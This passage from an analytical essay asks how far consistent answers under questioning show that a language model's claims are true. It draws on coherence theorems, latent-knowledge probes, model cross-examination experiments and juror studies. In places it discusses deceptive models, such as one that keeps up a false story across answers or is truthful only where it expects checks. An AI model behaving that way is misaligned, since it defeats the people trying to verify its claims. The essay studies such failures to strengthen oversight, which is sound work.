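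Vlastos's answer was that Socrates assumed that anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that entail its negation. If so, Socrates can always refute a false moral belief using other beliefs the person already holds, and someone who gives up those true beliefs instead will contradict themselves again later. The assumption also explains Socrates' confidence in his own views. Many past examinations suggest that his moral beliefs are consistent. If one of them were false, he would also hold true beliefs that contradict it. So if his moral beliefs are consistent, they must all be true.

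This is the strongest form of the objection about a richly connected world. If every false belief were held alongside truths that refute it, coherence would guarantee truth. But Socrates could support this assumption only by pointing to the people he had already questioned, and it is false of the machine that triples, whose only correct answer, the one for 0, contradicts none of the others. Whether a language model holds the truths that would refute its mistake depends on what it has learned, and the examiner usually can't find that out in advance.

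Hugh Benson replied to Vlastos that the elenchus cannot refute a thesis and does not need to. According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), he argues that Socrates' immediate aim is to refute the other person's claim to *know* something about ethics, and an inconsistency among that person's beliefs is enough for this. The examiner of a model can adopt the same aim. If the model contradicts itself, she has a reason to stop treating it as an authority on the subject, even if its original claim is true. She should be careful even about this, since language models sometimes abandon a correct answer just because someone doubts it. Benson's reading also doesn't support the inference that a model has knowledge because its answers are consistent.

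### Witnesses who agree

The classic case for trusting agreement comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. In a 1946 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Such witnesses could tell so many false stories that they would rarely tell the same one, so their agreement is good evidence that the story is true.

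Some numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a crime has n equally likely suspects. Each witness recognised the culprit with probability r and names him, and otherwise names one of the n suspects at random. If k witnesses independently name the same person, the odds that he is guilty are

(1/(n − 1)) · ((1 − r + rn)/(1 − r))^k.

With 100 suspects and r = 10%, one witness raises the probability of guilt from 1% to 11%. A second raises it to 60% and a third to 95%, even though each is usually guessing.

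The argument requires the witnesses to be independent and each to have some credibility. If the second and third only repeat the first, the probability stays at 11%. If the witnesses have no credibility (r = 0), the fraction raised to the power k in the formula equals 1, so the probability stays at 1% however many of them agree.

Laurence BonJour accepted the need for independence but denied the need for credibility. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that BonJour was wrong, at least on the standard definition of independence. If one report alone doesn't change the probability of the story, that report is equally likely whether the story is true or false. If two such reports are independent, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities in each case, so the pair is also equally likely either way and doesn't change the probability of the story. Michael Huemer, who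 published a similar argument in 1997, now rejects it and prefers other definitions of independence and of lacking credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis used a weaker notion of independence, for which Olsson's result does not hold.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent story is the more probable one, even when the witnesses are independent and credible. To see why, suppose two witnesses name the same person, in one case from two suspects and in another from ten. Agreement is more striking with ten suspects, and a well-known measure proposed by Tomoji Shogenji gives that case a coherence of 10 and the other a coherence of 2. The table shows the probability that the person is guilty.

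| Chance that a witness recognised the culprit | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 93% |

A measure that rates the case with ten suspects as more coherent gets the order wrong in the first row, and one that rates the case with two suspects as more coherent gets it wrong in the second. A measure can avoid both errors only by giving the two cases the same score, and then it doesn't distinguish them. Olsson's proof has this structure. Bovens and Hartmann also hold the initial probability equal, which avoids a possible objection that the person named was more likely to be guilty from the start when there were only two suspects. They compare two sets of three statements and again find that the more probable set depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

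These theorems still allow coherence to be a fallible sign of truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability under almost all the established measures of coherence. Other critics argue that the theorems hold too few factors fixed when they compare two sets of reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply promising but warns that holding more and more factors fixed could make coherence track truth by definition.

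### One model is not several witnesses

Independence is the condition a single model most clearly fails to meet. On the standard definition, two reports are independent if learning one would not change the probability of the other for someone who already knew whether the claim was true. One model's answers all come from the same training, so a misconception behind one answer probably affects the next. Within a conversation, the earlier answers are also part of the input for each new one. Questioning copies of the model in separate conversations removes this second problem, but the copies still share their training. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

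The condition of individual credibility is easier to meet, because a model that usually answers questions in a field correctly has some credibility there. But the examiner may have no track record to go by for a result at the edge of the model's abilities. The theorems also compare sets of reports with the same level of credibility. A model is usually far more reliable on simple follow-up questions than on the difficult claim they are meant to test, so she cannot assume it is equally reliable on both.

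Lewis's argument fails most badly if the model is deceptive. It works because several liars would tell the same false story only by chance, but a single deceptive model can repeat its false story in every answer.

The theorems of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson assume independent reports, so they do not strictly apply to answers from a single model. But Lewis's argument that agreement supports a story at all also requires independence, so it gives the examiner no reason to trust agreement among one model's answers.

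The difference matters when a model explains away an apparent conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane says that Tweety is a bird, Carl says that Tweety cannot fly, and Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which reconciles the first two statements. If Rick is an independent source, his report supports the other two. But suppose one model made the first two statements, the examiner pointed out the tension, and the model replied that Tweety is a penguin. A model defending both statements would look for such an explanation whether or not it was true. The reply makes the answers more coherent but confirms them much less than Rick's independent report would, unless the examiner can check what kind of bird Tweety is.

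### Searching for truth inside a model

An examiner has at least one reason to look for evidence beyond the model's words. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method whose feedback depends only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. A model that says what its evaluators would judge to be true can earn the same feedback as one that reports what it believes.

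Collin Burns and colleagues looked for consistency in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Their method, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), is called contrast-consistent search. The model reads each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations, turns each version into a probability that the answer is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Without any answer key, the researchers adjust the probe to make

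(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min{p⁺, p⁻})²

as small as possible across all the questions. The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from giving 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has these properties and that few other features in a language model are likely to have them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the condition perfectly. For example, a probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question contains the letter q, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms are 0. With 1,000 questions, there are 2^1000 such assignments, and the condition cannot distinguish the true one from any other, including its exact opposite.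 The researchers had to use known answers to decide which side of the probe meant "true", just as the examiner of the multiplying machine needed a known value.

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on several language models, including Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. Accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance, and in many runs the probe instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews perfectly. When the researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A standard statistical method that ignores consistency made similar predictions to contrast-consistent search, which suggests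 that the consistency condition contributed little.

They doubt that more consistency rules would solve the problem, because a capable model can represent what other people believe, and a simulated person's beliefs can obey the same rules as the model's own knowledge. This part of their case is a conjecture. They acknowledge that the probe in the Alice experiment may have detected only whether her word matched the word at the end of the text. A probe trained on a model that is answering truthfully has a related ambiguity. According to earlier work described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), it may track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. These differ only when the model starts to answer untruthfully, which is when the examiner needs the probe.

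Later work got much better results by requiring more than logical consistency. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. It subtracts points for simple contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct. The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same kind of model trained on external labels, and with contrast-consistent search.

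| Task | Internal coherence | Outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school word problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

The method also worked on a task where the model was much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it identified the man's post about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the human judges. This seems to contradict the argument that we cannot find the truth by looking for coherent answers.

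But the method relies mostly on mutual prediction, which depends on what the model learned beforehand. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rules, accuracy on the misconceptions fell only moderately. The rules were crucial for the choice of replies, because without them the search almost always gave every item the same label. In another test, the researchers declared that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, as they had expected, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favours the sun. Many labellings may be coherent, and the search finds the one that best fits what the model has already learned.

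*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the useful signal is already present in the pretrained model, and that coherence-based methods succeed when the model approximates well the process that produced the correct answers. This resembles Lewis's condition that witnesses must have some credibility before their agreement counts. The examiner therefore has to know that the model is already good at the kind of question she is asking, and she can't learn this from the coherence of its answers.

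Newer tests show that such methods can sort answers by something other than truth when it is more salient to the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods, including one that is related to internal coherence maximization but needs less computation. They did not test internal coherence maximization itself. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem cut the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. The researchers could measure these failures because they had the correct answers, and they warn that where nobody has them, such a method may fail without anyone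 noticing.

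## What a passed examination is worth as evidence

Coherence cannot show which set of answers is true, but passing an examination can still be evidence for a claim, because some false claims would have failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how often false claims fail and how often true claims fail.

Suppose an examiner questions a model about 100 claims, 50 true and 50 false. She rejects any claim for which her questions produce an apparent contradiction, which happens with 5 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. Of the 65 claims that pass, 45 are true, so passing raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to about 69%.

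Let a be the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of true claims she rejects, and d the share of false claims that her questioning exposes. A true claim passes with probability 1 − a and a false one with probability 1 − d. If she gave the claim probability p beforehand, its odds after a pass are

p/(1 − p) · (1 − a)/(1 − d).

The second fraction is the pass factor, the number by which a passed examination multiplies the odds that the claim is true. In the example it is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25.

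If an examination passes every true claim but also passes every false one, the pass factor is 1 and the examiner has learned nothing. The factor can fall below 1 if true claims fail more often than false ones, which might happen when a deceptive model prepares its false claims carefully but answers questions about its true claims without preparation.

### The ceiling on the pass factor

Some false claims survive every question the examiner can ask. The model may have made an honest mistake that also runs through its other answers, or it may have told a lie and worked out the rest of the story in advance. Let c be the share of false claims that survive in this way. However many questions she asks, at least a share c of the false claims will pass, so 1 − d is never smaller than c. And 1 − a is never larger than 1. Therefore

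(1 − a)/(1 − d) ≤ 1/c.

If one false claim in ten would survive any question the examiner could ask, a pass can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 10. That can raise a claim that looked 50% likely to 91%, but one that looked 1% likely to only 9%. For a pass to raise the second claim above 95%, no more than about one false claim in 1,900 could survive all her questions. That is a demanding requirement for surprising claims, which are often the ones people most want to test.

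The value of c depends on both the examiner and the model. A wider gap in inference or prediction raises c and lowers the ceiling. The share of errors that a model repeats consistently also changes as models improve.

### Why twenty passed questions are not twenty pieces of evidence

If questions worked independently and each exposed 30% of false claims, every further question would add as much evidence as the last. After twenty questions, 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, of false claims would survive, and the pass factor would be about 1,250.

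Now suppose that 10% of false claims survive every question, and that each question exposes a third of the others. The first question still catches 30% of false claims, so an examiner who saw only its results could not tell the two cases apart. The table shows how they diverge with more questions. In the last column, each question also produces a contradiction for 2% of true claims, and the examiner rejects a claim at the first contradiction.

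| Questions passed | Independent questions | 10% of false claims survive everything | The same, with 2% false alarms per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 35 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 1,253 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 40 | about 1.6 million | 10.0 | 4.5 |

In the last column the factor peaks at 13 questions and then falls. By that point nearly all the false claims that have passed every question are ones that never fail, while a true claim can still fail by accident, so another pass is slight evidence against the claim. This depends on rejecting a claim at the first contradiction, which is a bad rule for long examinations.

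Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, an article on how laypeople can choose between experts, works out when a second opinion adds anything to a first. Suppose X believes a hypothesis H and Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by

P(Y agrees | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, H is false).

If Y believes whatever X believes, as a disciple might with his guru, both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. Goldman points out that Y need not follow X every time for his agreement to add nothing. Y might follow X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

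Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that agreement can add evidence even without independence, and that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary depends on an illegitimate assumption. An examiner doesn't have to settle that dispute, because she needs only the ratio. In her case, X is the model's earlier answers and Y is its next answer. If the model works out each answer from its original claim, the next answer will fit about equally well whether the claim is true or false, so she gains almost no evidence from it. In the table's middle case, the first passed question multiplies the odds by 1.43 and the twentieth by about 1.001.

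The examiner does better by asking a different kind of question than by asking more of the same kind. A question is worth asking if it could expose a false claim that her earlier questions would have missed.

### Cross-examination between language models

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues measured how well such questioning works. The models they used are long out of date, but they reported enough figures to calculate a pass factor.

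The examiner model received a claim and wrote questions, which the examined model answered one at a time. After reading the answers, the examiner could ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds. It then had to call the claim "correct" or "incorrect". Between 9% and 15% of examinations ended without either verdict, and these counted as rejections. An average examination took six or seven questions.

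The claims were answers to questions from four collections: LAMA (facts to complete, such as where a peninsula lies), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (queries from real users) and PopQA (facts about people, places and works). The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each, all with answers they knew. No examiner in the experiment was weaker than the model it examined. GPT-3 questioned GPT-3, ChatGPT questioned ChatGPT, and ChatGPT also questioned LLaMA-7B, a smaller model that got fewer answers right on every collection.

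Take GPT-3 on LAMA, where the researchers ran each examination three times and went by the majority. Of GPT-3's claims, 79.8% were correct, so out of 1,000 claims 798 would be true and 202 false. The examiner caught 77.9% of the false ones (the "recall"), which is 157. Of all the claims it rejected, 80.7% were false (the "precision"), so it rejected about 195 altogether, and 38 of those were true. The false-alarm rate is therefore 38/798, or about 4.7%, and the pass factor is

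(1 − 0.047)/(1 − 0.779) ≈ 4.3.

A pass raised the probability that a claim was correct from 80% to about 94%. The same calculation for all four collections gives these figures. They are approximate because the published percentages are rounded and the researchers removed some ambiguous claims.

| Collection | Claims correct | False alarms | False claims exposed | Pass factor | Correct after a pass |
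|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 79.8% | 4.7% | 77.9% | 4.3 | 94% |
| TriviaQA | 74.2% | 5.1% | 72.1% | 3.4 | 91% |
| Natural Questions | 50.1% | 20.0% | 76.8% | 3.4 | 78% |
| PopQA | 43.9% | 19.8% | 71.4% | 2.8 | 69% |

These factors are useful but modest. They are much better than asking GPT-3 whether it is sure and accepting a yes, which exposed only 17.9% of the false claims on LAMA, for a pass factor of about 1.2. Without follow-up questions, the examiner caught 5.6 to 7.3 percentage points fewer of the false claims.

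These results don't establish the ceiling on the factor. On LAMA, one examination exposed 69.9% of false claims and the majority of three exposed 77.9%. Suppose each examination independently has a 69.9% chance of exposing any false claim. The majority of three would then expose 78.3%. Suppose instead that 15% of false claims pass every examination, and each examination independently has an 82% chance of exposing any of the others. The majority would then expose 77.9%. Among about 200 false claims, the two predictions differ by only about one claim. Yet more examinations could raise the factor without limit in the first case, but never above 6.7 in the second.

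The false alarms are a clearer sign that the three examinations were not independent. A single examination wrongly rejected about 4.8% of true claims. If these errors had been independent, taking the majority verdict would have cut the rate to about 0.7%, but it stayed at 4.7%. The examiner evidently rejected mostly the same true claims each time.

### False beliefs that support each other

Cohen and colleagues read 96 transcripts of examinations, half of which had reached the wrong verdict. When the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had also answered at least one question falsely in about 80% of cases, compared with about half when the examiner caught the false claim. The researchers suggest that in the failures the model may have held many false beliefs that were consistent with one another, which left the examiner few contradictions to find.

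In one of their transcripts, for example, the claim was that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Asked how many corners an octahedron has, the model repeated that there are eight and added that three edges meet at each, which is true of a cube. An examiner who then counted the edges would get 8 × 3/2 = 12, which is also the right number for an octahedron, so this check would reassure her. A better check would be Euler's formula, by which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for all such solids. If the model said that an octahedron has eight faces, as its name implies, the sum would be 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, which contradicts the formula. But if it kept describing a cube, it would say six faces, and it would pass because the sum would be 2.

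The 80% comes from at most 48 transcripts, because only 48 ended in the wrong verdict, and some of those were false alarms. A simpler explanation is that the examined model, which could see its own claim and knew the questions were about it, may have been sticking to what it had said instead of reporting settled beliefs. Questioning a fresh copy that had not seen the claim would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

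A second test in the same work supports the researchers' reading, though not conclusively. They asked the models to make up false answers and then examined those. GPT-3, judging by majority, rejected 98.5% of the invented answers on TriviaQA, 92.0% on Natural Questions and 88.0% on PopQA. For ordinary mistakes the figures were 72.1%, 76.8% and 71.4%. The inventions were slightly harder to catch only on LAMA. A model's other answers are less likely to fit a falsehood invented on request than a mistake it makes by itself. But some of the inventions were also absurd, such as placing Fontenay in Antarctica. And the models did not defend their inventions under questioning as a deceptive model would, so the high figures are weak evidence that the method catches lies a model tries to keep up.

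### What an examiner can know without the answers

Every figure in the table above depends on the answer key. Without it, an examiner questioning GPT-3 about LAMA would know only that she had rejected 19.5% of the claims. She couldn't tell from that rate whether her questioning works, because rejecting 19.5% of claims at random would give the same rate and a pass factor of 1.

The examiner could estimate the false-alarm rate by questioning the model about claims she already knows to be true, such as textbook theorems if she is examining mathematical results. The estimate applies to new claims only if false alarms are about as common for them, and the table suggests that they may not be. With the same model and procedure, the false-alarm rate was about 5% on the two collections where GPT-3 did best and about 20% on the two where it did worst. A claim at the edge of a model's abilities is probably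 more like those in the second pair.

She might estimate how many false claims she exposes by planting some falsehoods and counting how many she catches. With the invented answers on TriviaQA, she would conclude that she catches 98.5% of false claims and that the pass factor is about 63, but the pass factor for GPT-3's real mistakes was 3.4. Past mistakes by the model would make a better sample, provided that somebody found them by means other than her questioning. If she collects only the mistakes that her questioning exposed, she leaves out the ones that survive it.

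The ceiling is the hardest number for the examiner to learn, because it depends on how many false claims survive all her questions, and she can't tell those claims from true ones.

### Forecasts, where the answers arrive late

Forecasting partly avoids this problem, since the correct answers become known after the examination. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) extends the tests of Fluri and colleagues and gives them a common measure of inconsistency, which must be zero exactly when the forecasts obey the rule being tested. One version is based on arbitrage, which means making a sure profit from inconsistent prices. If a forecaster gives an event and its opposite a 60% chance each, someone can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, with a one-dollar payout for the winning bet. The seller takes in $1.20, pays out one dollar whatever happens, and keeps 20 cents.

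Once the outcome is known, anyone can compare a forecaster's inconsistency with its accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. For the rule about opposites, part of the relation between inconsistency and accuracy is exact. If the forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 1 + δ, subtracting δ/2 from each makes them add up to 1 and lowers the sum of their squared errors by δ²/2, whatever the outcome. For the pair of 60% forecasts, the sum of squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.50.

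So inconsistency of this kind always reduces accuracy, but here only slightly. After the repair, the forecaster gives both sides 50%, and its Brier score falls from 0.26 to 0.25, so the inconsistency accounted for only 0.01 of the original score. The rest came from ignorance, which the rule about opposites can't detect, because a forecaster that gives 50% to everything satisfies the rule perfectly while giving no information.

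Other rules might catch more, and more consistent forecasters may well tend to be more accurate, since better reasoning could improve both. Examiners can measure how strong that tendency is using questions whose outcomes are known. But the tendency would describe forecasters in general. To apply it to a single forecast, an examiner would also have to assume that the forecaster had not been trained on her rules, because such training could make its answers consistent without making it better informed.

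If she has resolved questions, she can also use them more directly, by counting how often the forecaster was right.

### Skill in argument and a record of being right

Goldman asks which kind of evidence helps a novice more. He traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In Goldman's version, a novice faces two experts who disagree, and she has no opinions in the field that she can use to judge between them. Much of what they say is "esoteric", meaning she can't determine whether it is true.

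A novice watching two experts argue may see that one has a reply to every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages to reply. She can't judge the replies, so the argument gives her no direct reason to accept the first expert's conclusion. But Goldman thinks the performance can be an indirect reason, because the best explanation for it may be that the first expert knows more, and someone who knows more is more likely to be right. He calls this a non-conclusive indicator. He trusts speed and smoothness much less, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too.

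The indicator is weaker for an examined model in two ways. First, Goldman's expert gains credit by answering another expert, who knows where the weak points are, whereas a model examined by a novice has answered only the objections a novice can think of. Second, the model has no rival whose failure to reply would make its success stand out. In terms of the pass factor, answering every objection supports a claim only to the extent that the model would have failed to answer if the claim were false. Language models produce confident answers whether or not the claim is true, as the *First Proof* organisers found.

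Goldman suggests that a track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past claims even when they can't judge the present ones, because a statement that is out of their reach at one time can be within it later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a person who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. Many such questions have a huge number of possible answers, so an expert who keeps getting them right is unlikely to be guessing.

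Suppose 20 of a model's earlier claims later became checkable and all 20 were right. If the next claim is of the same kind, and the examiner started with no idea how reliable the model was, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough probability of 21/22, or about 95%, that it is right. If the model instead passes 20 questions about a single claim, her probability for that claim may be far lower. She can also use the record to estimate how likely the claim was to be right before she asked anything, which she can't get from the pass factor.

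The weak point is the condition that the next claim be of the same kind. A new proof may be much harder than the claims that people could check, and a deceptive model might tell the truth wherever it expects a check and lie elsewhere. A novice can never check some claims. She can see whether a repaired machine works or an eclipse arrives on time, but no such observation will show her that 2.25 is the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. Goldman admits that a novice will often have no record to consult. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right. But a few proven experts can vouch for others, so a novice doesn't have to check everyone herself.

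He also recommends looking at interests, which are often easier to discover than competence. He cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. An examiner can account for such a fact before she asks her first question by giving the claim a lower starting probability.

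*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up the novice's problem in this form, although it agrees that a novice who tries to settle the experts' dispute herself is very unlikely to succeed.

### Whether cross-examination helps jurors

Courts have long relied on weak examiners. In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials and named cross-examination among the safeguards against any that got in. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing whether cross-examination works as a safeguard, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* includes her review of the results.

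Attorneys, who choose the questions, did badly. Kovera and colleagues gave them a description of a study that an expert planned to use in a sexual harassment case. Some read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. When the attorneys described how they would cross-examine the expert, they rarely mentioned such flaws, and they raised them as often against the sound study as against the flawed ones. An objection raised equally often in both cases has a pass factor of 1, so a study that escapes it is no more likely to be sound.

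Jurors miss many flaws when nobody points them out. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 adults eligible for jury service read about a child abuse case in which an expert described his own study of witness memory. They rated a sound version of the study above one without a control group, but not above one with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have biased the result.

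A missing control group is the flaw that people find easiest to see, and according to Kovera's review, a well-informed cross-examination in a 2015 experiment helped jurors recognise that a study lacked one. Cross-examination did not help with subtler problems. In *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) varied whether an expert's research measured what it was supposed to measure. Their mock jurors, who act as a jury in a simulated trial, gave the better research no more credit than the worse, with or without cross-examination. Simpler cues did influence them, such as whether other scientists generally accepted the work.

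A 2019 experiment is the most instructive for an examiner of models because the questioning fully exposed the flaws in the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes how Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera had 192 mock jurors hear an expert testify about an intelligence test. In some versions the test had low reliability, or the expert had known what result to expect. Under informed cross-examination, the expert stated how reliable the test was and, when she had known what result to expect, admitted that her expectations could have made the result invalid. The jurors still judged good and bad testing alike. Chorn and Kovera allow that their cross-examination may have been ineffective, but say it is unclear what else it could have included. The jurors heard the telling answers but did not see why they mattered. To expose a false claim,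 an examiner has to draw out such answers and also understand their significance.

An earlier experiment is less encouraging than its main result suggests. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, presented mock jurors with two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak. All the jurors heard cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials, and half also heard questions that exposed flaws in the weak expert's research. Those questions made individual verdicts more accurate. But only the weak expert faced them, so a juror could have reached the right verdict by siding against whichever expert was attacked, without understanding the criticism. When the jurors deliberated in groups, those on the right side were more persuasive the more they talked about the experts instead of the research.

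Questioning can also lower trust without improving judgment. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, found that jurors at a county courthouse considered a forensic dentist less credible after a cross-examination about subjectivity and bias. Such a loss of trust improves judgment only if flawed testimony loses more credibility than sound testimony. In another of the experiments Kovera reviews, jurors came to doubt both experts when the second criticised the first, unless the critic used a visual demonstration to show how each flaw undermined the conclusion.

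## Errors repeated consistently, and how they change as models improve

The ceiling on the pass factor depends on how many false claims survive every question the examiner can ask. Her simplest option is to ask the same question again, and several researchers have measured how many errors survive that. Repetition is a weak form of cross-examination, because an answer that never changes may still conflict with the model's other answers. Fewer errors will survive if she also asks better questions, so these measurements give an upper limit on the share that survives. They are still the best available evidence on how that share changes as models improve.

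### Wrong answers that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model keeps giving it when the question is repeated. They recorded the answer a model gave when it always picked the most likely next word, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness in the choice of words. If the first answer was wrong, they counted it as a self-consistent error when all 15 others meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error when even one differed. Nothing in the set-up encouraged false answers, so these were presumably mistakes rather than deliberate falsehoods.

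The definition is strict because all 15 further answers must match. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. The chance of 15 matches is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so this error would count as inconsistent more often than not. Yet an examiner who repeats the question once has only a 5% chance of getting a different answer. A short examination will therefore miss more errors than the strict count suggests.

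Tan and colleagues tested nine models, five from the Qwen family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama family (1 to 70 billion), on science questions from SciQ and on TriviaQA. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total. The models date from 2024 and the questions are short and factual, so it is unclear whether the same holds for current models and harder work.

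The next question is whether anything else reveals these errors. Tan and colleagues compared several error detectors, which score each answer by how suspicious it looks. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two right answers score 0.1 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.3 and 0.9, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

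The table shows the range of results for four models on the two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies across repeated answers) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
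| Probe trained on the model's activations, with known answers | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The first row partly follows from the definition. Semantic entropy sorts repeated answers into groups with the same meaning and computes

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all the answers mean the same thing, the result is 0, the lowest possible value. A self-consistent error therefore looks as trustworthy as an answer can look to this detector, and more trustworthy than a right answer that the model sometimes varies. That is why some of the scores are below 0.5.

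The other rows are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that those detectors fail. The model's own probabilities were hardly better than chance. Asking the model about its answer worked somewhat better, but worse than it did for inconsistent errors. The probes did best, but they need training on answers already marked right or wrong. An examiner could train one in a field she knows and use it in another. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on one question set and tested them on the other, AUROC for self-consistent errors was between 0.69 and 0.79.

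They also found that different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This may be partly because the Llama model is five times larger and got many of those questions right. The low overlap is the main evidence in favor of using a second model, though later work gives reason for caution.

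In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) looked only at questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, which were 14 of 46 difficult science questions. The models chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14. If their errors had been unrelated, apart from each model's preference for certain options, they would have matched on about 38% of the 14. A second model may well answer correctly where the first was wrong, but if it doesn't, it is more likely than chance to make the same mistake.

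### Better claims and less informative passes

When a model improves, its claims become more likely to be true before the examiner has asked anything. Passing an examination may also raise that likelihood by less, which is easy to confuse with the first change.

In this illustration with invented numbers, three models of increasing ability each make 100 claims. The examiner repeats every question many times and rejects a claim if the answer ever changes. Assume that true claims always pass, that errors which vary always fail, and that each model makes five errors that never vary.

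| True claims | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat | Pass factor | True after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 5 | 6 | 93% |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 94% |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 95% |

If p is the share of claims that are true and e the share that are repeated errors, the pass factor is (1 − p)/e and the probability that a claim is true after a pass is p/(p + e). With the weakest model, a pass raises the probability that a claim is true from 70% to 93%. With the strongest, the probability stays at 95%, so the examiner could accurately report that 95% of the claims that passed were true, even though passing was no evidence that a claim was true.

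The pass factor falls here because the number of repeated errors stays level while the errors that vary disappear. If the strongest model made only one repeated error and four that vary, the factor would be 5, and 99% of the claims that passed would be true. How the factor changes therefore depends on how fast each kind of error declines, which has to be measured.

### Agents that repeat their steps

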